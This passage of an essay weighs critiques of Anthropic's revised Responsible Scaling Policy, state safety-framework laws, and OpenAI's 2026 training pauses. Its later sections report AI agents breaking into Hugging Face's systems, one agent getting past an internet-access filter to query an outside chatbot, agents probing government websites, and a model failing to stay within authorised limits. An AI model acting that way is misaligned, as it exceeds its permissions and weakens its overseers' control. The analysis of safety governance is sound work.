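Johnson gave no evidence, but others did. Habryka reported that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company. He also cited Evan Hubinger's old statement that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Hubinger replied that he had been describing the policy at the time, and had not claimed that it would stay the same. Mowshowitz quoted better evidence, an admission by Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who favoured version 3.0. Thomas wrote that the original policy and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments look much more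 ironclad than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgement, included himself among those at fault, and thought the RSP had played some part in recruitment. Karnofsky also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression.

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, so revising it didn't break the policy's terms. But its employees had encouraged people to expect more than those terms guaranteed, and Johnson is right to complain about that. That doesn't mean Anthropic should have kept the old rule. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he still wanted the company held to account for having made the promise.

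Johnson thought the new policy was more dangerous. If the prospect of a pause created pressure to understate risk, Johnson argued, it was doubtful whether Anthropic could govern itself at all, yet the company had responded by committing to less. Johnson also argued that if nobody could measure the risk well, no AI company could know it was acting safely. Karnofsky had treated poor measurement as a reason to avoid fixed lines, but Johnson thought it called for more caution.

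On the first point, Karnofsky replied that he had meant psychological pressure, the kind that makes anyone reluctant to admit a mistake, and not pressure from executives. This doesn't answer Johnson's argument, which never depended on executives pressuring anyone. Karnofsky was more convincing when he denied that stricter rules are always safer, since a company can waste a lot of effort on a target it has no hope of meeting.

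Johnson overstated the change in one place, writing that Anthropic now promised only to be as safe as the least safe company. Anthropic still has to publish its reports and roadmap whatever its rivals do. Johnson's description is more accurate about the decision to stop. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that the company would do as well as its competitors or better if all of them were transparently doing the right thing. That leaves open what it would do if one of them were not.

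Johnson also complained that Anthropic had made no matching effort to create the political will for a coordinated pause, such as publicly stating that it would stop if everyone else did. A defender of the company pointed to its support for regulation, its funding of political groups and its trials of outside audits, but not to any such statement.

In 2024, Johnson had expected Anthropic to avoid a pause by reinterpreting a test that had been triggered. Instead, Anthropic rewrote the rule before a test forced it to choose. Revisions were also becoming routine, and the policy had reached version 3.4 by 8 July 2026. Johnson's remedy in 2024 was a red line, but a company can delete a red line from its own policy too. This makes Johnson's case for outside enforcement stronger than the case for clearer wording.

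It also bears on Johnson's disagreement with Hubinger about writing these policies into law. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers to have safety frameworks and follow them. A commenter under Karnofsky's post noted that Anthropic was the first company to change its framework so that following it no longer meant being bound by commitments. Johnson had feared that regulation would rest on weak plans, and a law that enforces a company's own plan does weaken when the company weakens that plan. Hubinger hoped that such laws would make stronger ones easier to pass, which could still happen.

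### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

Karnofsky had written in February that he didn't believe any leading AI company would pause or significantly slow down on its own because of a policy like this. Within seven months, OpenAI had stopped some of its training twice and withheld a model.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, during a test of their hacking ability, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's account of the work leading up to its GPT-6 Astra model, reports that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

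The break-in looks like the main cause, but a written threshold may have contributed. On 7 August, OpenAI had said it could not rule out that Astra would reach "critical", the top level in its framework, for hacking. Reuters (2026) reported that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. The threshold seems to have interrupted work before anyone had established that the model crossed it, which is how a scaling policy is supposed to work.

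OpenAI's response when Astra did cross the threshold was less encouraging. The company declared the model critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later, limiting its full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Crossing the framework's highest threshold led to restricted access rather than a halt. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's 2023 promise about which models it would keep developing, because that promise depended on scores measured after protections were applied.

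The second stop followed another incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India (2026). OpenAI ended that run, then said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press (2026) instead linked the decision to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. In both accounts, OpenAI stopped because of something its agents had already done. That evidence was close to the "smoking gun" that Johnson had predicted Anthropic would wait for.

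OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence against Johnson's pessimism. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the public release planned for October because, in internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. The decision came at some commercial cost. But no published threshold is known to have required it, and OpenAI could have released the model despite the same test results.
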